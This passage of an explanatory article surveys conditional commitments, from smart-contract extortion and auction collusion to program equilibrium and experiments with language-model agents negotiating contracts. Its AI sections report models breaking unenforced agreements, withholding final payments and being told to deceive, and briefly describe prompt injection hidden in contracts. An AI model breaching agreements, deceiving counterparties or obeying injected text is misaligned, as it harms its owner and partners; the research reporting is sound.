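| High | Low | €5 | €6 |
| High | High | €10 | €10 |

The supplier always earns €1 more from high production. The buyer's best response is high consumption, and each of them ends with €10.

Now the buyer makes a binding offer: "Pay me €3, or I will pay you €2 whenever you choose low production." If the supplier refuses, low production earns the supplier €1 more than high production, whatever the buyer does. The buyer responds with low consumption, which leaves the supplier with €6 (including the €2) and the buyer with €12. If the supplier pays the €3, they play the original game, and the supplier ends with €7 and the buyer with €13, so the supplier pays.

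An outsider can make the same kind of offer. This worries Ramírez and colleagues because anyone on a blockchain can deploy a binding contract. They also simulated players who learn by trial and error, and these players did not always settle on the outcome the theory predicts. When they did not, an outside extortionist would have done better to make no offer.

### Buyers who combine against a seller

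Conditional contracts can also help a group cooperate at somebody else's expense. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, consider three buyers who want two identical items. Suppose everybody knows that an item is worth $10 to the first buyer, $8 to the second and $6 to the third. In an ordinary auction, the two highest bidders each pay just over $6, enough to outbid the third.

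The $10 buyer now deploys a contract that bids 2 cents if the other two commit to bidding 1 cent each, and just over $6 otherwise. If they comply, the $10 buyer gets an item almost free, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second item for a cent.

| Value of the item to the buyer | Gain in the ordinary auction | Expected gain if all comply |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | $10 |
| $8 | $2 | $4 |
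| $6 | $0 | $3 |

All three buyers prefer the arrangement, and the seller's revenue falls from about $12 to 3 cents. The arrangement works only if the buyers' values are fairly close. If the item were worth $3 to the last buyer, the $8 buyer could expect to gain $5 from the ordinary auction and would refuse.

The items could be places in the next block on a blockchain, which users bid for through transaction fees. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that, if users' values for a place are spread evenly over a range, the scheme very probably works in large groups when users outnumber places by less than 53%. The leader may have to promise free places to the users with the highest values. On Ethereum, the scheme would remove only the tips that users pay to block producers, since everyone would still pay the compulsory base fee. The result is theoretical and depends on users having a good idea of what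 a place is worth to the others.

### Games that are immune

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if contracts leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players deploy them in. The simplest resilient game is one in which all players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it. More generally, a threat requires a bad outcome that the threatener can force and a better one that the threatener can push the victim into. Removing either outcome makes the game safe from that threat.

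But this kind of immunity also rules out helpful contracts. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first player can deploy a contract that commits them to cooperate only if the second player's contract also commits to cooperating. The second player's best response is to make that commitment, so both cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma therefore isn't resilient by Landis and Schwartzbach's definition.

Small differences in design can matter a lot. The escrow contract with the fallible oracle is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach compare it with an earlier contract for selling digital files, which needs no oracle. In that contract, the seller first publishes a code computed from the file, and in a dispute the contract checks whether the delivered file produces the same code.

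Suppose a file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60, and each side also deposits $20. In an honest sale, the buyer gains $40. A spiteful seller can instead deploy a contract that delivers the real file only if the buyer commits to disputing it, and otherwise delivers a fake. A buyer who refuses will dispute the fake, get a full refund and gain nothing. A buyer who complies gets the file and loses the $20 deposit for making a false claim, but still gains $20 overall, so the buyer complies. The seller earns $60, the same as in an honest sale, so the scheme only hurts the buyer. With the fallible oracle, the seller has no reason to provoke a false dispute, because the oracle might wrongly rule for the buyer.

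It is hard to tell in advance which games are safe. A game that is resilient when all players can deploy contracts stays resilient when fewer can, but the reverse isn't true. Landis and Schwartzbach construct a three-player game in which one contract changes nothing, but two let the first player force a worse outcome on the others. There is a quick test for two-player games in which everyone can see all earlier moves. With three or more players, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as games get larger.

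## AI agents that sign contracts with each other

The players in these proofs foresee every consequence of a contract before they accept it. Researchers have also tested contracts on AI agents, which make mistakes. These agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most of the recent ones run on a language model such as GPT or Claude, so they can negotiate in ordinary English as well as in code.

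### Payments between learning agents

Some of the early work used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let such agents agree to make payments to each other based on what each one does. These contracts make some actions less rewarding, but agents are still free to choose them.

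In the five-player pot, for example, the agents might agree that anyone who keeps points pays the others 0.5 for each point kept. An agent gains 0.4 by keeping a point but must now pay 0.5, so contributing is the best choice whatever the others do. If all five contribute everything, nobody pays and each ends with 30. The payment depends only on the payer's own action, which avoids the circularity of promises to match each other. Signing is the conditional step, because the contract binds nobody until the others accept it.

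*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some contracts of this kind rule out inefficient equilibria but can divide the gains very unequally. In the pot, an agent that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer might demand a fee of almost 20 points from each of the other four, because they would end with only 10 if they refused.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract, in which agents agree before the game to give each other a share of whatever they earn. They calculate the largest share agents can keep and still do best by cooperating. If the five players split what they give away equally, they can keep at most 60%. A player who contributes a point then loses 0.24 (60% of 0.4) and gets back 0.24 from the others (10% of the 0.6 that each of the four gains), so players gain by contributing if they all share slightly more. In the earlier ten-player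 game with a return of 20 cents on the dollar, players could keep only 20%. Willis and colleagues find that large groups have to share almost everything in some games, though cooperation doesn't always get harder as groups grow.

### GPT-4 agents picking apples

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, offered similar contracts to language models. Their main results come from GPT-4 agents. In each round, the software picked one agent at random to propose a contract, and all the agents voted on it. The paper describes acceptance as unanimous, but the instructions to the agents require only a majority.

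In the most complicated game, four agents moved around a grid picking apples, which grew back faster near other apples. The contract fined any agent that picked an apple in a sparse area and split the fine, whose size the proposer chose, among the others. In five runs of 20 rounds, contracts raised the average total harvest from 10.3 to 13.7, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13.

When only two of the four agents could use contracts, the total was 11.8. Those two earned 28.6% more than the two outsiders, and Yan and colleagues say the pair initially profited from the outsiders' ignorance of the arrangement. The outsiders responded by picking more aggressively, and the advantage shrank over time. They also picked more when the researchers told them how the contracts worked. The pair's advantage is the reverse of the usual result in the public goods games described earlier, where outsiders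 do better than the people who cooperate, but five runs are too few to show how often this would happen.

GPT-4 agents sometimes proposed or accepted contracts that restricted apple picking near them, then picked the restricted apples and paid the fine. GPT-3 and Claude agents declined contracts more often. *FRP-38*, a summary by the study's sponsor, Flashbots, describes GPT-4 as pro-social, but GPT-4 may simply have been bad at working out what the contracts would cost.

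A transcript from the study's public goods game supports this second explanation. Each agent could invest up to $100, and the total was multiplied by 1.2 and shared equally. GPT-4 proposed that anyone who didn't invest the full $100 should pay the others $50. The reported totals imply a group of five, in which keeping $100 leaves an agent $76 better off, so a $50 fine would be too small to deter it. The contracts still helped overall, since agents contributed fully in eight of ten runs and total earnings were 40% higher than without contracts. In one run, an agent rejected the contracts and kept its money, and the others began to copy it.

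Agents in the apple game did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long.

### Contracts in a three-player pot

Language models don't behave like people in public goods games, even without contracts. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that of 11 models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less, whereas human contributions usually decline. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length tend to free ride, so cooperation depends heavily on the model.

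Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Three players each had one unit to keep or contribute, and every contributed unit gave each player 0.5. Each player would get 1 if all three kept their units and 1.5 if all three contributed. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and told each model to maximize its own points.

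In the contract version, each player proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The players voted for the proposals they approved of, decided whether to accept the winner, and then played. In another version, they proposed and voted on a mediator, which would act for anyone who delegated to it and could base its actions on how many players had delegated. This mediator resembles the device that Gürdal and colleagues tested with students in Istanbul.

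| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average after better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no commitments | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Changing partners, with a record of past games | 1.05 to 1.09 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Contract | 1.44 | 1.50 |

With contracts, the models obtained 88% of the possible gain from cooperating. Under 94% of the contracts they proposed, contributing was at least as good for each player as keeping, whatever the others did. Mediators worked less well, partly because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often designed poor ones and partly because GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to them.

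The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. It suggests that competition between models can support cooperation when commitments or repeated play make it profitable. Without either, competition removed the little cooperation there was.

The overall average includes some bad deals. Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 1.5. Tewolde and colleagues comment that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". Claude's results varied so much that a few lopsided contracts may account for its low average.

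Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can also sustain full cooperation. Across the four games in the study, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A public record of past behaviour may therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation on platforms for AI agents.

### Contracts written in code and in English

The software enforced all those contracts perfectly, and they were simple enough to write as a short list of payments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the contract matters. Two copies of the same model had to cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One began with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help.

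The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises without a contract. On average across six models, the players failed to keep 32% of them, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The other models were GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-235B and two versions of Llama 4.

In the code version of the contract, the players agreed which squares each would pay for, and the software transferred the chips automatically. In the English version, a separate model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in English.

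The judge was highly accurate, so misreadings do not explain why the English contracts failed. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares on average, but the players needed help with four. They had to arrange the remaining help as they went along, and players with English contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as players with the other kind. When players with English contracts turned down a deal, they usually said that the contract already covered what they needed.

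On boards where one player could finish alone, the code contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded a better deal in return for its help, but the models rarely managed this.

Even the contracts written in code depended on the players' actions. The software checked which square a player moved to, not which program or model chose the move.

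### When nobody enforces the contract

Newer models negotiate better, but they don't necessarily honor their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate as a caterer and a customer. The two sides agreed on prices, deliveries and payments over 11 weeks, and nobody enforced the agreements. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, though about 15% of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal.

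Prices could rise and ingredients could spoil, so it would have made sense to agree on what would happen if a delivery fell short. The models included such clauses only when the researchers prompted them to. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that agents will write detailed conditional commitments on their own.

To test whether the models kept to agreements, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and a partner program that complied until the model broke the contract. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically withholding the last payment once everything had arrived. This earned it about 6% more than a program that kept to the contract. Making the contracts easier to satisfy did not reduce breaches.

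The researchers told the models only to maximize their own payoff, so the results don't show how agents would behave if told to act honestly. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. Putting the final payment in escrow would remove the opportunity to breach that GPT-5.6 Sol took most often, without relying on its instructions, as long as someone could confirm the deliveries.

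### Language models that read programs

Language models can also play something close to Tennenholtz's game. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, two agents running on the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received the other's source code before it chose its moves. The agents then rewrote their programs ten times, each time after seeing the other's code and the results.

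The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less after that. The agents mostly switched to simple rules based on past moves, such as copying the opponent's last move, which they found worked about as well and were hard to exploit. They still adapted to each other between rounds by rewriting their programs. Reading code might matter more for a one-off pledge, where there are no past moves to respond to.

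Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave some agents cooperative instructions and told others to deceive their opponents when doing so was advantageous. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations could last in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder coin-collecting game, agents told simply to maximize their payoff displaced both.

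Reading code well enough to rely on it is a separate skill. The researchers also asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and program names that hinted at behavior, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. If an agent in a group of five judged each of the other four programs with 88% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 60% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but in a large group even a small error rate makes at least one mistake likely.

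A 2013 tournament had similar difficulties. Programs received each other's code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). The paper proposes writing strategies in prose and having a language model interpret them. A stray space in the code would then no longer prevent cooperation, but everyone would have to trust the model's reading of vague clauses.

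None of these experiments had more than two agents reading each other's programs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models write strategies for larger public goods games, but the strategies are given only the number of others who cooperated. One strategy stops contributing when cooperation falls below a threshold, so it is a contribution schedule rather than a program that reads other programs.

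### Agents with money to spend

Outside the laboratory, agents can already make payments. Two of the best-known standards, Coinbase's x402 and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, appeared in 2025 and were designed for purchases. Under x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Under Google's protocol, the user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, which gives the seller evidence that the user authorized the purchase.

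As first published, neither standard made a buyer's payment depend on what other buyers had pledged. An agent can instead pledge alongside others through an ordinary crowdfunding contract on Ethereum, because the network checks whether a signature is valid, not whether a person or a program produced it. The agent would face the same risks as human backers, including flawed code and creators who never deliver.

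### How agents differ from human pledgers

Owners can start and stop agents whenever they like. Wyse and colleagues point out that agents may therefore lack the stable reputation that keeps people honest. If an agent breaks a promise, its owner can replace it with a new one. Owners could also enter hundreds of agents in a scheme that counts participants, such as Snowdrift or quadratic funding, so these schemes would need to check who owns each agent.

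Copying makes it easy to submit identical programs, as Tennenholtz's construction requires, but two agents that run on the same model won't necessarily cooperate. All the pairs in Wyse and colleagues' experiment were copies of one model, and they still broke nearly a third of their promises.

Agents can read a long contract much faster than people can, which could make it practical for many parties to negotiate detailed conditions. But Yan and colleagues warn of injection attacks, a risk people don't face, in which somebody hides text that makes a language model do what the attacker wants. An agent that read such text in a contract might accept terms its owner would never have agreed to. Yan and colleagues suggest restricting contracts to a limited set of terms and checking them with ordinary software.

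Agents may also be able to prove that they have forgotten something. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers a seller who can't prove that information is valuable without revealing it. An agent could inspect the information for the buyer, then delete it if the buyer decides not to pay. Similarly, members of a group could tell an agent how much a public good is worth to them, and the agent could delete their answers after using them to set a threshold or refund bonus. Members might disclose more than they would to a company, though they could still understate the value, hoping to pay less.

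### Proving what an agent runs

Both forgetting and program equilibrium require evidence of which program is running. An owner can publish an agent's prompt or its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and then run something else. Schlegel and Sun note that an owner may also change the code after others have inspected it.

One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally see into or alter. The hardware can sign a statement of which code it is running, which is called remote attestation. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed language models by no more than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, so it is practical for AI agents. It isn't fully secure, because researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing and patterns of memory use.

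The statement also has to cover the prompt. Sajja and colleagues found that a short additional instruction turned models that often broke contracts into ones that usually kept them. Yan and colleagues found that words such as "maximize" or "exploit" could change behaviour markedly. Knowing for certain which model a partner uses is therefore not enough if the partner's owner can add private instructions.

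Even with the weights and the full prompt, nobody can reliably work out what a language model will do in every situation. Tennenholtz's program takes one line to describe, but a large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that have no simple interpretation. Other parties can test a copy of the model, but its answers may vary between runs, and the real negotiation may involve a situation they didn't test. Often they can't get a copy. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents may only be able to send each other questions, or may know little more than which company made the other's model. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated more when they had more information about each other.

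A more practical approach is for a model to write a short program and give it control of the money. The other parties then need to understand only the program, which they can inspect and test before they commit. But the model's owner can still use other funds, or another agent, to work against the agreement.

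## Conditioning on pledged actions and conditioning on source code

A program that controls somebody's money can respond to what the other parties pay or read the programs that determine what they pay. Most devices in use respond to payments or pledges, while Tennenholtz's programs read each other. The choice affects which agreements are possible, how easily they collapse and how much the parties need to know about each other.

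### Rules that respond to actions

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study commitments that depend on actions. Each player commits to a reaction function, which sets their action for every combination of actions by the others. All the rules apply at once, unlike the schedules in the Zurich experiment, so the outcome has to be a fixed point, where each player's action is what their own rule prescribes. Each player would deploy a smart contract containing their rule and a deposit that limits what they can owe. A coordinating contract would then find a fixed point, make the payments and return the rest of the deposits.

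A set of rules can have several fixed points or none. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the fixed point they like best, and count the set as an equilibrium only if all players like the same one best. When two players match each other in a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer the fixed point where they cooperate, so they judge the rules by that one. If no fixed point exists, Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank the result below every outcome of the game.

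With two players, rules can support any outcome that gives each player at least their guaranteed payoff, which is the most they can secure whatever the other does. Each player commits to play their part if the other does, and otherwise to take the action that hurts the other most.

With four or more players, rules can support any outcome at all, however bad it is for some of them. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, had already stated both results. To see how the second one works, suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee hold 10 points each, and every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each of them. Under the plan, Ann gives all 10 points and the others give nothing, which leaves Ann with 4. They sit in a circle in that order, and all four commit to the same rule:

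*Follow the plan, unless the player before you follows it and the player after you doesn't.*

If Ann keeps her points instead, Ben still follows the plan, because the player before him has broken it. Under their rules, Cal must then copy Dee, and Dee must do the opposite of Cal. No combination of actions satisfies both rules. In the model, that is worse than ending with 4 points, so Ann follows the plan.

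This depends heavily on how the model ranks contradictions. If the coordinating contract returned all deposits when the rules clashed, Ann would be willing to cause a clash to keep her 10 points. Refunds would therefore rule out any outcome that leaves somebody with less than 10 points, which is also the limit Reischmann found for the conditional contribution mechanism.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard call their construction highly artificial, partly because the rules don't depend on what the players earn. They therefore restrict attention to safe rules. A rule is safe if it leaves the player with at least their guaranteed payoff, which is 10 points here, whatever the others do. Ann's part in the plan fails this test, but matching the other player in a prisoner's dilemma passes it. If playing safe is already an equilibrium of the original game, as it is in the pot, safe rules can support any outcome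 that improves on it for everyone. Some other games have no equilibrium in safe rules. Bastianello and Ismail, like Heitzig, instead narrow down the outcomes by requiring that no group can gain by changing its rules together.

### Matching the average

For public goods, Gudmundsson and Hougaard look for a rule under which a player never gives less when others give more. They also require that, when all the other players share a rule, a player following the rule they seek does at least as well as by switching to the shared one. Finally, the rule must respond in the same way to situations that give the player the same payoff. The others' contributions to the pot affect a player's payoff only through their total, so the rule can't depend on who gave what. The only rules that meet all these requirements match the others' average contribution, rounded up or down to a whole number.

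The direction of rounding matters a lot. Suppose three of the four players match the average of the others' contributions and the fourth gives nothing. The coordinating contract can start with 10 points from each matcher and apply their rules repeatedly until nothing changes. At the first step, the other players' contributions to be matched are 10, 10 and 0, an average of about 6.7.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
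|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each matcher gives, rounding down | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each matcher gives, rounding up | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody contributes until the calculation stops. If the matchers round down, nobody gives anything and the free rider ends with 10 points, compared with 16 if all four had given everything. If the matchers round up, they each give 2 points and end with 10.4, while the free rider ends with 12.4.

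That is less than the 16 a player gets when everyone gives everything. Giving nothing beats giving everything only if the return on each point is below about 0.29. When the others round up, a player does better by giving 8. The others then face an average of 9.3, round it up and keep giving 10, so the player who gave 8 ends with 17.2 and the others with 15.2. Full contribution is therefore not an equilibrium when everybody rounds up. When the others round down, they drop to 8 too, and the player who gave 8 ends with 14.8.

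Rounding up isn't safe here either. If only one other player gives a point, a player who rounds up must give one too and gets back only 0.8.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard also simulated how rules might evolve in the game from the Zurich experiment. Each run started with 500 free-riding rules and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with altered copies of the best. After 15 billion games across 100 runs, the typical surviving rule was very close to rounding down the average when others gave a lot. The match was less exact at lower contributions, which rarely came up in the later games. The average schedule that Fischbacher and Gächter measured in people rises less than half as steeply. The simulation always chose the highest fixed point, which favours rules that cooperate.

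Rounding down makes free riding unprofitable, but even in a large group, a single holdout brings everyone down to what the holdout gives, as under MacKay and colleagues' lowest-pledge rule. Suppose 999 people match the average and one person, through stubbornness or carelessness, gives nothing. The average is then just below 10, so the matchers drop to 9, then to 8, and eventually to zero. This is less of a problem under the conditional contribution mechanism because its players can choose to tolerate a few free riders.

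### What programs can tell apart

A rule that responds to actions isn't always enough to identify who started a fight. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players, here called Ann, Ben and Cal. Ben and Cal can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Ann can leave them alone or punish one of them by transferring 3 of that player's points to the other.

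| Ben | Cal | Ann | Ann gets | Ben gets | Cal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Leaves them alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Leaves them alone | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Punishes Ben | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Defects | Defects | Punishes Ben | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Defects | Defects | Punishes Cal | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Ann can't deter Ben by herself, because he still gets 8 by defecting, so Cal has to defect too. But Ann then faces two defectors, just as she would if Cal had defected first and Ben were punishing him. If her rule depends only on their actions, she has to respond the same way in both cases. Either Ben or Cal can then get 11 by defecting first, and only the threat of a contradiction could stop them.

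Tennenholtz's programs don't have this problem, because they check whose text has changed. Each program contains a separate punishment for every other player. If Ben submits a different program, Cal's program defects, Ann's program punishes Ben, and he gets at most 5.

A commitment conditioned on source code can also depend on why the other party cooperates. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates both with another FairBot and with a program that always cooperates. A more demanding program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. A rule based on actions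 can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, because both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot because FairBot passes up the easy gain from defecting against unconditional cooperators. Others might consider PrudentBot a bully and use the same kind of test against it, by writing a program that cooperates only with those that can be shown to cooperate with unconditional cooperators. This program would accept FairBot and copies of itself, and refuse PrudentBot. That would protect third parties, but the new program and PrudentBot would defect against each other even though both cooperate with FairBot. The more a program can check about another, the more grounds its author has for refusing to cooperate.

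### How proofs settle a circle

If two FairBots each wait for proof that the other will cooperate, it seems equally possible that both cooperate or that both defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, determines which happens. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself.

Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If the system could prove it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds that proof and cooperates. The two programs don't have to be copies or even use the same programming language. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that people can't be fully transparent to one another in this way.

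The same logic can also produce defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that seems more generous, because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. But two copies of this program defect if they can search through long enough proofs, since each finds a proof that the other will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, a program that can consider only proofs of up to 10 characters finds none, so it cooperates and loses out, while one that can consider proofs of up to a billion characters finds a proof and defects.

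So whoever writes the programs resolves the circularity by choosing what the programs try to prove. Gudmundsson and Hougaard instead need an assumption about players' favourite fixed points, and the conditional contribution mechanism needs a rule that selects the largest contributions. Programs need no such rule, but their results are hard to predict. Although the seemingly generous program and its stricter counterpart each take only a few lines to write, Duclaux and colleagues did not work out what happens when the two meet until 2026.

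### Drawing lots and sharing secrets

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the circularity that arises when two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50. Each shop's advertisement promises to undercut the other's posted price rather than its final price. If both post $500, both sell at $450.

Their commitments can also use a lottery. Suppose two players want something that only one can have. If both fight for it, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Programs that randomize independently can't give each player more than about 3.1 on average, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. Under Kalai and colleagues' scheme, each player submits a random number between 0 and 1 along with their commitment. The commitments add the two numbers, drop any whole part,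 and give the prize to one player if the result is below a half and to the other otherwise. Neither player can improve their odds by choosing a particular number, so each expects 5. If either refuses to take part, the other fights.

Kalai and colleagues add that the method extends to more players. A group that needs three of its five members to contribute could use it to decide who gets to free ride.

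Programs can also make disclosure conditional. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example about war. A country could avert an attack by letting foreign inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable. With conditional commitments, the country could reveal its strength and its weak point only if the other country had committed not to exploit the weak point. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's reaction functions do not make disclosure conditional, because their model assumes that everyone already knows all the payoffs.

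### The price of reading code

With two players and two possible actions, each player has only four reaction functions to choose from, but infinitely many programs. Gudmundsson and Hougaard see this simplicity as a major advantage of their approach. But the number of reaction functions grows quickly with the size of the game. With four players who can each give 0 to 10 points, the others' contributions can combine in 1,331 ways, so a player has 11^1331 possible rules, a number with 1,387 digits. Average matching stays simple because it uses only the total of the others' contributions, so it needs just one entry for each total from 0 to 30.

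Average matching also tolerates small differences much better than text comparison. If three players match the average and the fourth always gives 9, all four end up giving 9. If three players instead submit Tennenholtz's program and the fourth submits one that always gives 9, or even 10, the three give nothing. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

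The more flexible alternatives also have limits. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Simulating it is easier, but they show that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support every outcome that text comparison can. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces text with numerical settings that jointly determine how the players act. For symmetric games with two players and two actions, it calculates how strongly each player's settings must affect the other's behaviour before selfish learning leads to cooperation instead of defection.

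All these programs must also be open to inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. A reaction function requires much less disclosure. Once the deposits are in escrow and the rules are fixed, nobody has to understand why another player chose a particular rule or what else that player's software does.

### The devices side by side

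| Device | What the condition refers to | Who enforces it | Who picks the outcome | Whose conduct stays unbound | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory schedule | Others' average contribution | Experimenter | A die picks whose schedule counts | The other players, who can't see it | 50% to 79% cooperated conditionally, some through confusion |
| Conditional contribution mechanism | Number or total of contributions | Computer | A rule favouring the largest contributions | Free riders whom others tolerate | 93% contributed, against 60% without it |
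| Delegation to a mediator | Everyone's consent | Computer | Experimenter sets the terms | Nobody, once all consent | 10 of 12 groups agreed to full contributions in most rounds |
| Crowdfunding threshold | Total pledged | Platform | Creator sets the goal | Creator, after payment | About 41% reached their goal; about 9% of funded projects didn't deliver |
| Refund bonus | Total pledged | Whoever holds the money | Organizer sets goal and bonus | Organizer, after success | 67% funded with early bonuses in the laboratory, against 43.5% without |
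| Matching pledge | Others' gifts | Usually the lead donor's word | Lead donor sets rate and limit | Other donors | 19% more per letter; higher rates did no better |
| Popular vote compact | Other states' laws and electoral votes | Officials and courts | The 270-vote threshold | Non-members, and officials who defy it | 222 votes; never in effect |
| EU climate pledge | "Comparable" cuts by others | Nobody | The EU itself | Every government | Higher target never adopted |
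| Pledges on a blockchain | Coins pledged or deposited | The network | Organizer sets the target | Organizer, after payment | 134 Flipstarter projects funded |
| Quadratic funding | Number and size of gifts | Platform | A formula | Recipients, and donors who collude | Over $8 million in Gitcoin's last five numbered rounds |
| Contracts between AI agents | Acceptance, then actions | Software | Agents propose and vote | Conduct outside the contract | 88% of the possible gain in one three-player game |
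| Reaction-function game | Others' actions | Smart contract, in theory | Players' shared favourite fixed point | Conduct outside the game | Proofs and simulations |
| Program equilibrium | Others' programs | Computer | The programs | Nobody, within the game | Proofs, and trials with pairs of programs |

### Which devices come close to program equilibrium

Crowdfunding pledges belong with reaction functions because they depend on what other people pledge. Somebody who pledges $50 to a $10,000 campaign has in effect committed to pay $50 if the other pledges come to at least $9,950, and nothing otherwise. Once pledges reach the goal, everybody paying and nobody paying are both consistent with these commitments, and the platform always chooses payment. Refund bonuses change what backers get if the campaign fails, but payment still depends on the total pledged. Hearn's Bitcoin pledges replace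 the platform with a network that enforces the condition more reliably, but money from an organizer topping up their own campaign still counts the same as money from a generous backer. The conditional contribution mechanism is the most developed of these schemes because each player can set their own condition.

Among the devices that people have tried, agreements that need everyone's consent come closest to program equilibrium. They include the mediator in Istanbul and, at the signing stage, contracts between AI agents. In both, each party is bound only if the others have accepted the same terms, and a computer carries out those terms.

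Kalai and colleagues describe ordinary contracts in much the same way. A buyer and a seller could each sign any of the contracts in an estate agent's office, but a sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one, which they will probably do if they can talk first. Signing a shared document also avoids the stray-space problem, because nobody has to write an identical text independently. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that most conditional commitments in society may need several parties' consent in this way. The drawback is that such a contract covers only the people who sign it, whereas FairBot can cooperate with a program that its author has never heard of.

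The popular vote compact has the right kind of condition because it refers to the text of other states' laws, but officials may still refuse to carry out the compact. Smart contracts usually have the opposite problem. The network runs exactly the code that people have read, but most of that code checks only deposits and dates. The contracts that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse depend on one another, as Tennenholtz's programs do. The main difference is that players deploy the contracts one after another instead of simultaneously, which gives the first player an advantage.

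The remaining devices are only distantly related. Laboratory schedules bind the people who write them, but the other players can't see the schedules and so have no reason to respond to them. In a matching pledge, usually only the lead donor makes a conditional promise, and in quadratic funding only the sponsor's money depends on what others do. The EU's climate pledge was too vague for another government to know what would trigger it.

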